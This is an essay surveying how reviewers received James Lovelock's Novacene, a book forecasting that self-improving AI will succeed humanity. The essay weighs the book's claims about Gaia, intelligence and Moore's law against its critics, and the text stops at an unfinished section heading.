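# How reviewers and commentators received James Lovelock's Novacene

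## What Novacene argues and who reviewed it

*Novacene: The Coming Age of Hyperintelligence* is the last book by the British scientist James Lovelock, who produced it with the journalist Bryan Appleyard and saw it into print in July 2019, the month he turned 100. In it he predicts that artificial intelligence will soon replace humanity as the leading intelligence on Earth, and he tells his readers not to be afraid. ("Hyperintelligence" is his word for what most writers call superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human.)

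Lovelock (1919–2022) trained as a chemist and worked as an independent scientist from 1961. He invented a detector sensitive enough to find traces of CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, in the air over the Atlantic. He is best known for the Gaia hypothesis, and the forecast in *Novacene* builds directly on it.

### Gaia and Daisyworld

The Gaia hypothesis holds that life and its surroundings form one system that keeps the Earth habitable. Lovelock came to it in the 1960s, when NASA wanted a way to look for life on Mars. He compared the two planets' atmospheres and concluded that living things are the reason Earth's is chemically unstable while that of Mars is stable. In the 1970s he and the microbiologist Lynn Margulis developed the idea into a theory.

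Lovelock's favourite evidence is the Sun. Stars like it brighten as they age, and Meehan Crist, reviewing *Novacene* in the London Review of Books, quotes his figure of a 20 per cent rise in solar output over 3.5 billion years, which would have been enough to heat Earth's surface to 50°C and sterilise it. Lovelock argues that this didn't happen because life kept changing the atmosphere in ways that kept the planet cool.

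Daisyworld, a computer simulation that Lovelock and the atmospheric scientist Andrew Watson devised in 1983, shows how life could regulate a planet's temperature without intending to. It models a planet of black and white daisies orbiting a star that slowly brightens. While the planet is cold, the black daisies do better because they absorb sunlight and stay warm, and as they spread, they warm the whole planet. When the star is brighter, the white daisies gain the advantage because they reflect sunlight, and their spread cools the planet. As a result, the temperature holds roughly steady for a very long time while the star gets hotter.

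Some critics were not persuaded by the Gaia hypothesis. The evolutionary biologist Stephen Jay Gould called Gaia "a metaphor, not a mechanism". Mossman (2019) explains in a New Statesman profile of Lovelock that Gould's complaint was that the hypothesis described a stable planet without showing what kept it stable. The ecologist David Abram replied that "mechanism" is a metaphor too, which is true but does little to answer Gould's complaint. Others objected that the Earth cannot be an organism because it does not reproduce. Lovelock answered that an organism 4 billion years old has no need to, as Appleyard reports in *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia* (2020). His answer doesn't address the difficulty that there is only one Earth, while natural selection works on populations of competitors.

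Daisyworld partly answers Gould's charge. It supplies a mechanism, but for an imaginary planet, and the mechanism works because the trait that helps each daisy (its colour) also happens to push the climate in the direction daisies need. The side effects of real organisms may not be so helpful. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, whom Crist quotes, thinks that where they are, it is a fortunate by-product. Watson himself later backed away from the claim that any living planet will regulate its climate, and suggested that complex life could only have evolved on a planet whose climate happened to stay stable. The weaker claim, that life strongly shapes the air, the oceans and the temperature, is now standard Earth science. The biologist Ford Doolittle, an early critic of Gaia, told Mossman that he is working on a version of it that would make sense to Darwin.

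The forecast in *Novacene* depends on the stronger claim that organic life is what keeps the planet cool and will continue to be.

### Three uses of sunlight

Lovelock divides Earth's history by what happens to the Sun's energy. In the first stage, photosynthesis, organisms began turning sunlight into chemical energy. Their waste product, oxygen, was harmful to life at the time, but life adapted to it.

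The second stage began in 1712, when Thomas Newcomen put his steam engine to work pumping floodwater out of coal mines. The engine gave people access to far more coal, and so to sunlight that plants had stored long before. Lovelock stresses that it spread because it was profitable. He dates the Anthropocene, the age of large-scale human influence on the planet, from this machine, and he sees that age as another product of evolution rather than a crime.

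In the third stage, sunlight becomes information. Lovelock calls this stage the Novacene, a coming age in which electronic intelligence, rather than humanity, does the most to shape the Earth. His scheme rests on the metaphysical claim that the bit, the unit of information, is the basic particle of the universe. Krzanowski (2021), a philosopher whose review essay sets out the book's argument step by step, reads him as saying that Gaia drives evolution from forms of life that run on energy towards forms that run on information.

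Lovelock calls the new beings "cyborgs", by which he means self-sufficient organisms made of engineered materials. Manfred Clynes and Nathan Kline coined the word in 1960, and most people now use it for a mixture of flesh and machine, but Lovelock's cyborgs have no human flesh. They design and build themselves. In Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), a text adapted from the book, he calls them our offspring because they will descend from AI systems that people have already made. His main example is DeepMind's work. Its program AlphaGo learned the board game Go partly from human play, and its successor AlphaZero learned without human examples. He thinks the next step is a system that can improve and copy itself, after which natural selection will continue with a new kind of material.

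Lovelock expects cyborgs to think about 10,000 times faster than people. He told BBC Science Focus, in *James Lovelock*, that signals travel about 10,000 times more slowly along neurons than along copper wire, and he applies the same ratio to thought. He reckons people are ahead of plants by about the same factor, and much of the book's picture of the future depends on that coincidence. Elsewhere he goes further and predicts that cyborgs will become thousands and then millions of times more intelligent than us. Faster signals alone would not achieve that, so he is also counting on the machines to keep redesigning themselves.

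The timing of all this is less clear. In a New Zealand Herald article, Appleyard writes that cyborgs will rule the world by the end of this century. The science writer Corey Powell, who interviewed Lovelock for Discover magazine, notes that Lovelock never defines "soon", which could mean decades or millennia (Powell (2019), in *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future*). Lovelock told BBC Science Focus that the Novacene had already begun.

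### The cooling argument

Reviewers discussed Lovelock's cooling argument more closely than any other part of the book. It is his answer to why such beings would put up with us, and it has three steps.

In *Gaia's Fever*, an excerpt from the book, Lovelock argues that machines need a cool Earth and sets the limit at a global average of 47°C. Water vapour traps heat and a warmer sea gives off more vapour, so past a certain temperature the warming feeds itself until the planet ends up like Venus. On the way there, the oceans would turn into a kind of steam that dissolves rock, and nothing could live in it, silicon-based or otherwise. Lovelock grants that 47°C is very unlikely in any future we can imagine, since the present average is about 15°C, but he suspects that something like 30°C might be enough to start the runaway warming. Appleyard's paraphrase, that AI beings will probably be as vulnerable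 to heat as humans, makes it easy to misread this argument as a claim about overheating circuits.

Cooling the Earth requires organic life. Tiny sea creatures build shells out of carbon, the shells sink, and over millions of years they become chalk and limestone. The cliffs of southern England contain carbon that life removed from the air in this way. Lovelock credits this system with lowering carbon dioxide to 180 parts per million 18,000 years ago, compared with about 400 when he was writing. He had earlier thought that the Earth could stand several degrees of warming. He changed his mind when he considered that an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption might disable the system, and that an old planet that was already warm might never recover. Cyborgs would therefore inherit an ageing Earth and a brightening Sun, along with a working cooling system.

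The claim that organic life includes humans is the least supported step in the argument. Lovelock told BBC Science Focus that the kingdoms of life have to cooperate, and that plants are indispensable because something must capture sunlight. He said the human contribution is "more on the intelligence level than the metabolic level". This fits awkwardly with his case, because the cyborgs will have abundant intelligence of their own.

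From these steps he concludes that people and machines will not go to war, because each side needs the other: "Gaia will keep the peace." But he treats this mutual need as temporary, and how long it would last is unknown. In the Nautilus text, cyborgs need the organic world "initially at least", and he hopes for a "peaceful retirement" for humans during the first stage of the changeover. He also concedes that the machines could deflect sunlight with mirrors in space. Later, in a passage Tom Chivers quotes in UnHerd, "organic Gaia will probably die", and an electronic ecosystem will take its place.

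### Humans as plants, and the waking cosmos

During the reprieve, cyborgs would see people roughly as people see plants, as creatures that hardly seem to move or react. Lovelock imagines cyborg scientists exhibiting live humans, and compares this to Londoners going to Kew Gardens to look at the plants. He means the plant comparison to be reassuring, and told BBC Science Focus that people like plants and have all kinds of relationships with them. He also compares people to a pet dog, which lives well enough in a house it doesn't understand or control.

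Lovelock accepts the demotion because he thinks humans are the only beings anywhere who understand the cosmos. Evolution took 3.7 billion years to get from the first simple life to such a creature, and he thinks the universe, at 13.8 billion years old, is too young for this to have happened twice. In support, he cites the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked where the others were if they existed. Lovelock argues that an earlier civilisation would have built its own cyborgs, which would be everywhere by now.

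Lovelock argues that the cosmos has come to know itself through humans, and that cyborgs will be better equipped to continue this work. He compares humanity to the first photosynthesising organisms, which created the conditions for what followed. He draws on *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*, in which the physicists John Barrow and Frank Tipler consider whether the universe exists to produce intelligent life, and he speculates that the final aim might be to turn the whole cosmos into information. The theologian Marius Dorobantu named the general idea that humanity's cosmic role is to bring superintelligence into being and then give way the "midwife proposal".

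Lovelock welcomes intelligent machines but condemns autonomous weapons, which can kill without a human decision. The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock* reports that he considers work on them both foolish and deadly.

### How the book came about

By Appleyard's account, Lovelock had recently become mentally alert again after coming off opiates that doctors had wrongly prescribed for pain. He then delivered a strange and unexpected 55,000-word text that baffled the publisher. It was passed to Appleyard, who had known Lovelock since 1988 and had wondered at their first meeting whether he was deranged. Appleyard wondered again when he received the text, but then saw its point. With the publisher anxious and time short, he spent three months cutting, clarifying and organizing the text, and "added some poetry". It is therefore hard to say how much of the finished wording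 is Lovelock's own.

Lovelock told Powell that he wrote the book partly to support his family and partly because he couldn't help wondering where the idea of a self-regulating planet would lead. Allen Lane published it in Britain on 4 July 2019, and MIT Press published it in the United States.

### The reviews

Steven Poole reviewed the book for The Guardian a week before publication, and The Week Bookshop's *Novacene by James Lovelock* summarises his review. Many of the other reviewers had a stake in the subject. Chivers had just written a book about people who fear that AI will go badly wrong. John Gribbin, in *When Computers Rule the World*, discloses that he is Lovelock's friend and biographer. Russell Warfield wrote *The Next Evolutionary Step* for Resurgence, a green magazine, although Lovelock had quarrelled with the greens for decades. Besides the Discover interview, Powell wrote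 a feature for NBC News (Powell, 2019). Scholarly reviews came later, among them *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a review essay that pairs *Novacene* with *Falter*, by the climate writer Bill McKibben.

UnHerd's archive lists Chivers's piece under Wednesday 10 July without a year. The year is probably 2019, when 10 July fell on a Wednesday. Warfield's review appears in the contents of Resurgence issue 317, *Where Do We Grow From Here?*, which covers November and December 2019.

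| Author or title | Outlet | Date | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steven Poole | The Guardian | 27 June 2019 | Newspaper |
| Tom Chivers | UnHerd | 10 July 2019 | Online magazine |
| Unsigned | The Economist | 25 July 2019 | Magazine |
| John Gribbin | Literary Review | 2019 | Magazine |
| Roger Lewis | The Daily Telegraph | 16 August 2019 | Newspaper |
| Corey Powell | NBC News | 25 August 2019 | News feature |
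| Russell Warfield | Resurgence & Ecologist | November/December 2019 | Magazine |
| Marius Dorobantu | European Society for the Study of Science and Theology | 2019 | Scholarly |
| *Artificial Intelligence* | Nature and Culture | December 2020 | Scholarly |
| Meehan Crist | London Review of Books | January 2021 | Magazine |
| Roman Krzanowski | Philosophical Problems in Science | 2021 | Scholarly |

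## Why admirers praised the book

Reviewers who liked *Novacene* mostly liked how ambitious its idea was, Lovelock's personality as a writer, and his refusal to be gloomy about the planet. Very few of them said he was right about AI.

### The size of the idea

The Economist called the book "mind-stretching stuff" but mostly summarised it. It repeated Lovelock's advice not to panic and his hope that cyborgs will save humankind along with themselves, without saying whether to believe either. The reviewer came closest to a judgment in saying that Lovelock "defies categorisation" as a thinker. The website Bio Based Press also responded to Lovelock's breadth of view, with a mixture of respect and horror, and called his picture of the future "challenging, to put it mildly".

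Gribbin praised the book more highly than either. He points out that few people produce a new book in their hundredth year, and fewer still one with original ideas. He considers *Novacene* as important and accessible as anything Lovelock had written, and his only complaint is that it is short. He also posted his whole review on the book-rating site Goodreads, where he admits that the idea of turning the cosmos into information, stated baldly, "sounds like science fantasy, not even science fiction", but thinks Lovelock backs up his claims with "sound scientific reasoning".

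Gribbin endorsed the book's argument more strongly than any other reviewer. He finds Lovelock's case that intelligent life exists only on Earth sound, because life may be common in the galaxy but hardly ever become intelligent. On AI, he cites AlphaZero, which started with only the rules of chess and within 24 hours played better than any human. He repeats Lovelock's complaint that human programmers write "absolute junk" because they pile new code on top of old, whereas cyborgs would start afresh and do far better.

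Gribbin also retells an example about airliners, which carry three autopilot systems in case one fails. In extreme conditions, the computers may be unable to cope, and they are programmed to hand control back to the pilots. The pilots, after years of learning to trust the machine, must then take over at the worst possible moment, and several fatal crashes have happened this way. Gribbin suggests that a system like AlphaZero could learn to fly by trial and error, "although that could work out expensive in aircraft".

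The joke points to a real difference, since AlphaZero could lose any number of practice games without consequence. If someone solved that problem, Gribbin's examples would support the claim that machines will outdo people at many tasks, which is a substantial part of Lovelock's forecast. But they have no bearing on whether such machines would need organic life, or on the idea that sounded like fantasy, that the universe is turning into information.

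### The voice

Much of the reviewers' praise was for Lovelock himself. Steven Poole, in The Guardian, admired his clear explanations and "mischievous wit". In the Financial Times, Stephen Cave, a philosopher who then ran a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence, called the book "the collected wisdom of an elder of our tribe". Martha Gill wrote in The Times that she had never read "a jauntier book about artificial intelligence taking over the world". The Cave and Gill quotations come from excerpts. The publisher chose to print Cave's line, and Gill's comes from her opening sentences, which Penguin Random House reproduces, and from a summary of her review by The Week Bookshop.

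Gill's compliment is a little pointed. She opens by asking whether robots are going to kill us all, and answers on Lovelock's behalf that they might or might not, and that it isn't very important. She enjoys the contrast between the subject and his tone. Powell noticed the same contrast when he interviewed Lovelock, and called him possibly the happiest pessimist he had ever spoken to. When Powell asked how he could stay optimistic while expecting a post-human Earth, Lovelock replied that at past a hundred an optimistic view "is the only one worth having". It's a good answer, though it reflects his temperament rather than humanity's prospects.

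Cave's professional subject was AI, so he would have been well placed to endorse the forecast, but the line the publisher printed is about the book's wisdom, its wit and how little time it takes to read. If he had written a stronger sentence about the forecast, the publisher would probably have used it.

### Relief from green guilt

Poole liked the book for a political reason, welcoming it as an antidote to the "crypto-Christian guilt and self-loathing" he finds in a lot of older green writing. Lovelock was a hero of environmental thought who did not think industry was a sin, and he favoured nuclear power. Appleyard describes him as seeing engineering and technology as the only path to salvation, and describes the greens as wanting to ban fossil fuels and take people's cars away. In Ireland, Business Post's *Could artificial intelligence turn out to be mankind's ultimate salvation?* called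 the book fascinating and well timed, since Europe was going through one of its hottest summers on record. A reader who had spent that July on climate news might well have welcomed a famous scientist who expected an interesting future.

Not all environmentalists objected to the idea of humans handing over to a successor. Russell Warfield, writing in Resurgence, was willing to accept it.

Poole's contrast between Lovelock and Christian guilt is only partly right, because Lovelock drops the self-loathing but keeps the Christian story of a fall followed by a late redemption. In a passage that The Economist quotes, he says that whatever harm people have done to the Earth, "we have, just in time, redeemed ourselves" by becoming parents and midwives to the cyborgs.

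Vallely (2019), in the Church Times column *Don't dismiss Lovelock's prophecies*, also picks up the book's religious theme but takes a darker message from it. He says that Lovelock sees a parable in the expulsion of Adam and Eve from the garden, and that *Novacene* predicts climate change will kill about 80 per cent of humanity by 2100, with the survivors living near the North Pole under the care of cyborgs. That figure seems to come from Lovelock's much gloomier statements of a decade earlier, and it's hard to square with a book that other reviewers found jaunty. Vallely may have been praising Lovelock's earlier views rather than those in the book.

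### Who thought he was right

Mustoe, in *Book review of Novacene*, is one of the few admirers to call Lovelock's predictions plausible. He was working on a book arguing that humans could not live on Earth without wildlife, so he was already sympathetic to Lovelock's claim that living things keep the planet habitable. That claim is better supported than the forecast.

Some ordinary readers also liked the book without being convinced by it. About 64 per cent of the roughly 2,500 people who had rated it on Goodreads gave it four or five stars. But one reader, Peter Tillman, thought it was worth four stars "up to the cyborg stuff" and marked it down for the rest. Another found the arguments "not particularly compelling" but enjoyed the book, and recommended it as a brilliant eccentric's last playful provocation.

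A reader who posted a review in September 2025 was more inclined to believe Lovelock because AI had become part of daily life. When he asked Google's Gemini to check his review for errors, it answered in under five seconds, and he felt "useless in comparison". He had also used AI to identify a flowering shrub while on holiday in the South Australian desert. It told him that such native plants were crucial to the web of life there, and he wondered whether Lovelock might have a point. The chatbot was repeating what ecologists have written, so its answer is weak evidence of what a self-designing machine would care about. But his experience does show how the first half of Lovelock's forecast, that machines would outpace people, became easier to believe as people used AI.

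More often, admirers defended the forecast by pointing to Lovelock's record. According to The Week Bookshop's summary of her review, Gill argued that Lovelock had often had mad ideas that proved right, so no one could rule out his claim that people may one day "provide the decoration" for robots, as flowers do for us. She still found it tempting to dismiss some of his claims, including this one, as crazy. Vallely argues similarly, reporting that Lovelock told Shell executives in 1965 that climate change would be their biggest problem by 2000.

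This view has some merit. Scientists did mock Gaia, and Appleyard's list of those who did includes the evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith, who called it "an evil religion", and the ecologist Robert May, who called Lovelock a "holy fool". Highfield, in *With Gaia Abandon*, a review of Jonathan Watts's 2024 biography of Lovelock, recalls that people first ridiculed the idea as new-age nonsense. Much of it later became part of ordinary science. The New Statesman introduced *The Gaia guy*, Poole's (2014) review of two earlier Lovelock books, by saying that earth systems science now uses many of Lovelock's ideas, though people are "still allergic to the name Gaia".

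Lovelock's record is a reason to read his next mad idea carefully, but a much weaker reason to believe it, partly because the people who cite the record tend to count only his successes. Vallely's own list includes Lovelock's claims in 2008 that nothing could be done about climate change and in 2014 that people would just have to move to more habitable places. Appleyard adds that in the 2014 book Lovelock suggested that warming wasn't such a big problem, and that he has since changed his mind again. These positions can't all have been right. Lovelock's successes were also in the chemistry of the air and the workings of the planet, while the reassuring part of *Novacene* depends on what machines will want.

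### The book as provocation

Other admirers said it didn't matter whether the forecast was true. In excerpts from his Sunday Times review, James McConnachie says the book is not closely argued but makes you think. A Guardian editorial of July 2019 went further and treated Lovelock as a kind of poet, whose words cannot be tested.

Appleyard grants that Lovelock's ideas sound crazy at first but says they make sense "once you tune into Lovelock's wavelength", which takes an effort of imagination that many people can't or won't make. He borrows an explanation from the philosopher John Gray, who said at Lovelock's hundredth birthday party that Lovelock relies on "mosaic thinking", meaning that he finds his direction when scattered ideas form a pattern. Appleyard therefore sees Lovelock's changes of mind about warming as a virtue, because he was "thinking in public" while better-trained spokespeople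 stuck to their soundbites.

Lovelock would probably have agreed with much of this. According to The Economist, his most impassioned argument in the book is that language has cursed humans by forcing them to think causally, step by step, at the expense of intuition, which he considers a truer guide to reality. He told the magazine that most of his inventions came to him by intuition. Hildyard, who introduces a later book of conversations between Lovelock and the curator Hans Ulrich Obrist, is sympathetic. She quotes him as saying that we know friends and lovers as whole persons, not as a sum of livers, skin and blood. She suggests that he could be comfortable with AI going far beyond human science because he had always been modest about how much he knew.

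Poole praised the book but called this strand of it a "ropey running attack" on logical thinking. Many good ideas do come from intuition. But Lovelock could test his intuition about a detector by building it and seeing whether it found CFCs over the Atlantic, while nothing has yet tested his intuition that cyborgs will want to keep us.

Lovelock seems to have held the details of his forecast loosely. Powell asked him why cyborgs had to have bodies, when they might exist entirely inside computers. Lovelock said that this was a good point, and that he had chosen to consider one form "and left it at that". When Powell asked what a world run by cyborgs would be like for people, Lovelock said that he couldn't imagine it, and that he had tried because it would have helped the book. He spoke as someone would about a thought experiment, which fits McConnachie's reading quite well.

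This defence gives readers no particular reason to expect a peaceful Novacene. If *Novacene* is there to make people think, a frightening future would do that just as well. Yet Lovelock tells his readers not to be afraid, which is good advice only if his forecast is roughly true.

The defence is also hard to reconcile with the appeal to Lovelock's record. Gaia won over scientists to the extent that it stopped being poetry. With Daisyworld, Lovelock and Watson gave other scientists a model they could inspect and criticise. If *Novacene* deserves patience because Gaia eventually succeeded, it should go through the same process, but an admirer who says its words can't be tested is excusing it from that. Appleyard's appeal to tuning in also gives a sceptic no way to be right, because it treats anyone who remains unconvinced as having failed to tune in.

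### How much the praise is worth

The two warmest advocates are also the two closest to Lovelock. Gribbin, his friend and biographer, says that if the book had been the ramblings of a once great mind, he would, as a friend, have ignored it. This is meant to show that his praise is sincere, and it probably is, but it also means that he would only have published a favourable review.

Appleyard edited the manuscript and shares credit for the book, so he is partly defending his own work when he explains how to read it. The Spectator introduced his 2022 tribute to Lovelock as one to "his friend". He knows better than anyone how the book came together, and his account is valuable on what Lovelock meant, but it isn't an independent opinion that Lovelock was right.

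Poole's praise is better evidence because he also found fault with the book. In The Guardian, he praised the clarity with which Lovelock explains "the hard science behind such speculation", separating the science, which he found clear, from the speculation Lovelock builds on it. Unfortunately, Penguin's page for the paperback gives the sentence as "The hard science is explained with beautiful clarity". It omits "behind such speculation" without an ellipsis, although it uses one for a later cut, and the shortened sentence reads as praise for a book of hard science.

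The same page makes McConnachie seem keener than he was. Penguin quotes him calling the book "restlessly thoughtful and forward-looking" but leaves out his remark that it isn't closely argued. Of the seven quotations in Penguin Random House's American list of praise, only Cave's and Gill's are about *Novacene*. The other five are about Lovelock, and one calls him the most influential scientist and writer since Darwin.

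## Complaints about missing evidence and weak science

*Novacene* has no references. Tom Chivers, writing in UnHerd, thought this unforgivable in a science book, because it left him no way to check Lovelock's claims except by googling likely phrases. Meehan Crist, in the London Review of Books, found the omission maddening. The contents page of the Czech edition, *Novacén* (2022), lists 23 short chapters, an envoi, acknowledgements and an index, but no notes or bibliography. A footnote in the first chapter gives the source of a line by George Orwell, but the translator added it.

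The lack of sources matters less if Lovelock only meant to provoke, as some admirers said. Crist particularly minded it because Lovelock isn't always reliable. Her example comes from George Monbiot's review of Lovelock's 2014 book. Lovelock had supported the claim that a ban on the pesticide DDT after Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) led to a huge rise in malaria deaths. In fact, the United States let companies keep making DDT for export, and malaria rose in many countries because mosquitoes became resistant, as Carson had foreseen.

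Chivers complains of "hugely confident claims", while Crist notices a lot of "maybe" and "perhaps". Both descriptions fit, because Lovelock tends to hedge the details but not his basic premises. He pictures cyborgs as spheres, "entirely speculatively", but is certain that intelligent life arose only once and that Moore's law still works.

In an excerpt from his Daily Telegraph review, Roger Lewis writes of "rambling optimism". Crist makes a similar complaint at more length, comparing the book to a patchwork of transcribed conversations and occasional rants. Chivers picks out a passage in which huge transmitters at the poles keep the planet cool by beaming junk mail and advertisements into space. Appleyard had three months to put the text in order, which may account for some of the rambling.

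### Football-playing bees

In one of his checks, Chivers looked up Lovelock's passing remark that bumblebees "have been seen to play football". He concluded that the animals were honey bees, and admitted that such a minor detail had annoyed him.

But Lovelock was right. *Bumblebees show cognitive flexibility by improving on an observed complex behavior* (Loukola, Perry and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which bumblebees moved a ball to a target. Bees that had first watched a live or model bee do it learned the task more efficiently than those that had watched a magnet move the ball or had no demonstration. They also improved on what they had seen by using the ball nearest the target, even when it was a different colour. Science News' *Score! Bumblebees see how to sink ball in goal* reports that they were buff-tailed bumblebees and earned a sip of sugar solution for each goal.

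"Football" is a loose description, since there were no teams, but Chivers's correction seems to be a mistake. The mistake strengthens his complaint about references, because he checked the claim and still ended up correcting a true statement. A footnote would have taken him straight to the paper.

### Vulcan and the case for intuition

One of Lovelock's examples in his case against step-by-step logic is Vulcan, a planet that doesn't exist.

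In 1846 astronomers found Neptune within a couple of hours of looking for it. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier had worked out from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus that another planet must be pulling on it. He then found a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit and reasoned in the same way. Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, shifts slightly with each orbit. The pull of the other planets explains more than 500 arcseconds of this shift per century (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree), but leaves about 45 unexplained. From 1859, many astronomers believed that an unseen planet close to the Sun caused the remaining shift, and several people reported seeing it. In November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that his new theory of gravity, general relativity, accounted for 43 arcseconds without an extra planet.

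Lovelock regards Vulcan as a failure of "cause-and-effect logic". Chivers replies that Einstein found the answer with maths, so the kind of thinking Lovelock attacks succeeded in the end. Chivers dates the Vulcan idea too early, to the early 19th century, but his objection is a good one. Le Verrier had used the same reasoning successfully for Neptune. It failed for Vulcan because it relied on the false premise that Newton's law of gravity was exactly right. Thomas Levenson, who wrote a history of the episode, told MIT News that Vulcan "wasn't a crazy idea at all", and that Einstein started from a logical contradiction between Newton's account of gravity and his own earlier theory of special relativity.

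Einstein's working papers give Lovelock a little more support than Chivers allows. Janssen and Renn (2021), in *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury*, report that in 1913 Einstein and his friend Michele Besso tested a draft of general relativity on Mercury and got only 18 arcseconds. Einstein kept quiet about the result and went on working on the draft, which Janssen and Renn consider perfectly rational. In 1952 he wrote that his final equations "would still be convincing" even if the perihelion had not moved at all, so his confidence did not rest only on matching the observations. But the reason he gave was a theoretical argument, that the equations do away with a fixed background that affects everything and is affected by nothing. He also listed the 18 arcseconds in 1915 among his reasons for dropping the draft.

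The 1913 manuscript also contains a mistake that bears on Lovelock's argument. The first result was 1,821 arcseconds, more than three times Mercury's entire shift, and Einstein wrote "independently checked" beside it. He almost certainly realised that the figure was 100 times too big. Besso seems to have found the cause, which was that they had made the Sun ten times too heavy in a formula that squares its mass. A feel for the right answer was enough to tell that something was wrong, but Besso needed the written steps to find the error.

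Lovelock also offers a more general defence, writing that "dynamic, self-regulating systems" like Gaia "wholly defy a logical explanation that uses step-by-step arguments". Bio Based Press reports him as saying that nobody can prove the Gaia hypothesis by thinking in terms of cause and effect. Crist finds this defence "a bit hand-wavey and circular", since it amounts to telling critics that they can't understand the theory because it is beyond their understanding.

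Crist traces the idea to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which influenced Lovelock from early on. In 1979 he wrote that in cybernetics "cause and effect no longer apply". This is partly right, because a thermostat controls the heating and the heating changes what the thermostat measures, so it makes little sense to ask which comes first. But an engineer can still explain a thermostat one step at a time, by going round the loop. Lovelock and Watson did the same for Gaia with Daisyworld, which, as a computer program, runs step by step. Crist's charge holds, because Lovelock could not have built his best argument for Gaia if self-regulating systems couldn't be explained this way.

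Lovelock expects cyborgs to share his preference. He thinks they will be more intuitive than people because they won't build their thinking around speech, and that they will communicate telepathically. Dorobantu (2021), in *Why the Future Might Actually Need Us*, thinks he has this backwards. Psychologists believe much of human thought is intuitive, whereas computers have historically been better at explicit reasoning. The point about computers was already doubtful in 2021. Dorobantu himself explains that modern AI learns patterns from examples instead of following rules, and that some of its abilities arguably resemble intuition. A worse problem for Lovelock is that language has turned out to be central to the leading AI systems since 2019, which have learned largely from human writing.

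### Alone in the universe

Chivers's first example of an unsupported claim is that life "can only have evolved once in the observable universe", which he says is still fiercely disputed. But Lovelock's sentence, as Ellis quotes it in *Currently Reading*, is about the chain of events "required to produce intelligent life", so it doesn't rule out simpler life elsewhere.

Lovelock does offer an argument, based on how long evolution took to produce a thinking creature. He says that if the solar system had taken a billion years longer to form, nobody would have had time to develop technology to protect themselves from the warming Sun. He concludes that the universe is too young for intelligence to have arisen twice.

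Lovelock's conclusion doesn't follow, because evolution could be running on any number of planets at once. By his own figures, there are about two trillion galaxies with hundreds of billions of stars in each. The age of the universe limits how long each planet has had, but it is little guide to how many succeeded. To estimate that number, he needs to know how improbable the chain of events is on a single planet, and he has only one example.

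There is a better case for the same conclusion. Researchers often estimate the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins. They usually put in one best guess for each factor. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, use an invented example to show how badly this can mislead. In their example there are nine factors, and each could equally well be anything from 0 to 0.2. Taking the midpoint, 0.1, for all nine gives each star a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a civilisation. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and an empty galaxy is practically impossible. But if you repeatedly pick each factor at random from its range, the galaxy turns out empty about 21 per cent of the time, because a few low factors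 are enough to make the product tiny.

They then applied the method to the real equation, where by far the biggest uncertainty is how often life begins. Before considering the lack of any evidence of aliens, they put the chance that we are alone at 52 per cent for the galaxy and 38 per cent for the observable universe. Including that lack of evidence raises the first figure to between 53 and 99.6 per cent and the second to between 39 and 85 per cent, depending on which evidence they use. Failed searches for radio signals make little difference. The highest figures come from the absence of any sign that a civilisation has spread through the galaxy. This is close to Lovelock's argument that if other civilisations existed, their cyborgs would be everywhere by now.

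Lovelock may well be right that we are alone, but he is wrong to say that this is clear. Sandberg and colleagues stress that their result describes the state of our knowledge and isn't a new measurement. Their result also depends mostly on the origin of life, rather than on the long evolution of intelligence that Lovelock emphasises.

Dorobantu's objection is more serious, because it applies even if Lovelock is right. Lovelock holds both that intelligent life is a "freakish one-off" and that the cosmos favours intelligence. Dorobantu asks why such a cosmos has produced only one example in so much space and time. Lovelock could answer that a cosmos with a purpose needs to succeed only once, but one success in 13.8 billion years would look the same as the very unlikely accident he spends a chapter arguing for.

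### Moore's law

In the 1960s Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals, which came to be about every two years. Lovelock says that "Moore has been proved right" and expects Moore's law to keep working, so that big steps in AI will take years, then months and finally seconds. Crist points out that the growth in transistor numbers had shown signs of slowing.

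She was right about that, and the mechanism has another problem. Under Moore's law, each doubling takes two years, so the law alone would never shorten the next one to months, let alone seconds. For that to happen, the machines would have to speed up improvement itself.

Lovelock's conclusion that progress is speeding up has held up better than his reliance on Moore's law. AI has advanced very quickly since 2019, and much of the progress has come from better algorithms and from companies buying far more chips. Neither requires transistors to keep shrinking on schedule. Chivers considered the book useless as a guide to the future but agreed with Lovelock that progress is speeding up, on the grounds that each improvement makes the next one easier. Dorobantu describes a stronger version, in which an AI that is good at programming AI builds a better one, which builds a better one still. Lovelock's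 cyborgs already redesign themselves, so he could have made his argument without Moore's law. It is less certain that the steps will ever take seconds, since someone still has to build the chips and power stations.

Krzanowski also doubted the conclusion. In his 2021 review essay, he wrote that machines whose general intelligence exceeds ours seem dubious in the near term, because we don't know what human intelligence is based on or whether another material could reproduce it. He considered AlphaZero "not even close". He contrasted Lovelock, an AI enthusiast, with the AI researcher Michael Wooldridge, who foresaw no such machines, and asked which of them we should believe.

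Lovelock was no expert on AI, but the experts did not all agree with Wooldridge. Dorobantu cites a 2016 survey of 550 of them, most of whom expected human-level AI between 2040 and 2050. The examples Krzanowski uses to show that creative people make bad prophets also work against him, because both men are famous for expecting too little. Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine", and Thomas Watson is supposed to have said that the world needed about five computers. Krzanowski's own expectation that AI would continue to beat people only in narrow domains quickly became outdated.

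He is more convincing when he says that Lovelock never explains how cyborgs would evolve. A self-sufficient electronic species would have to mine its own raw materials and make its own parts, and we can't infer how it would do either from the fact that AlphaZero taught itself to win at chess.

### Information as a substance

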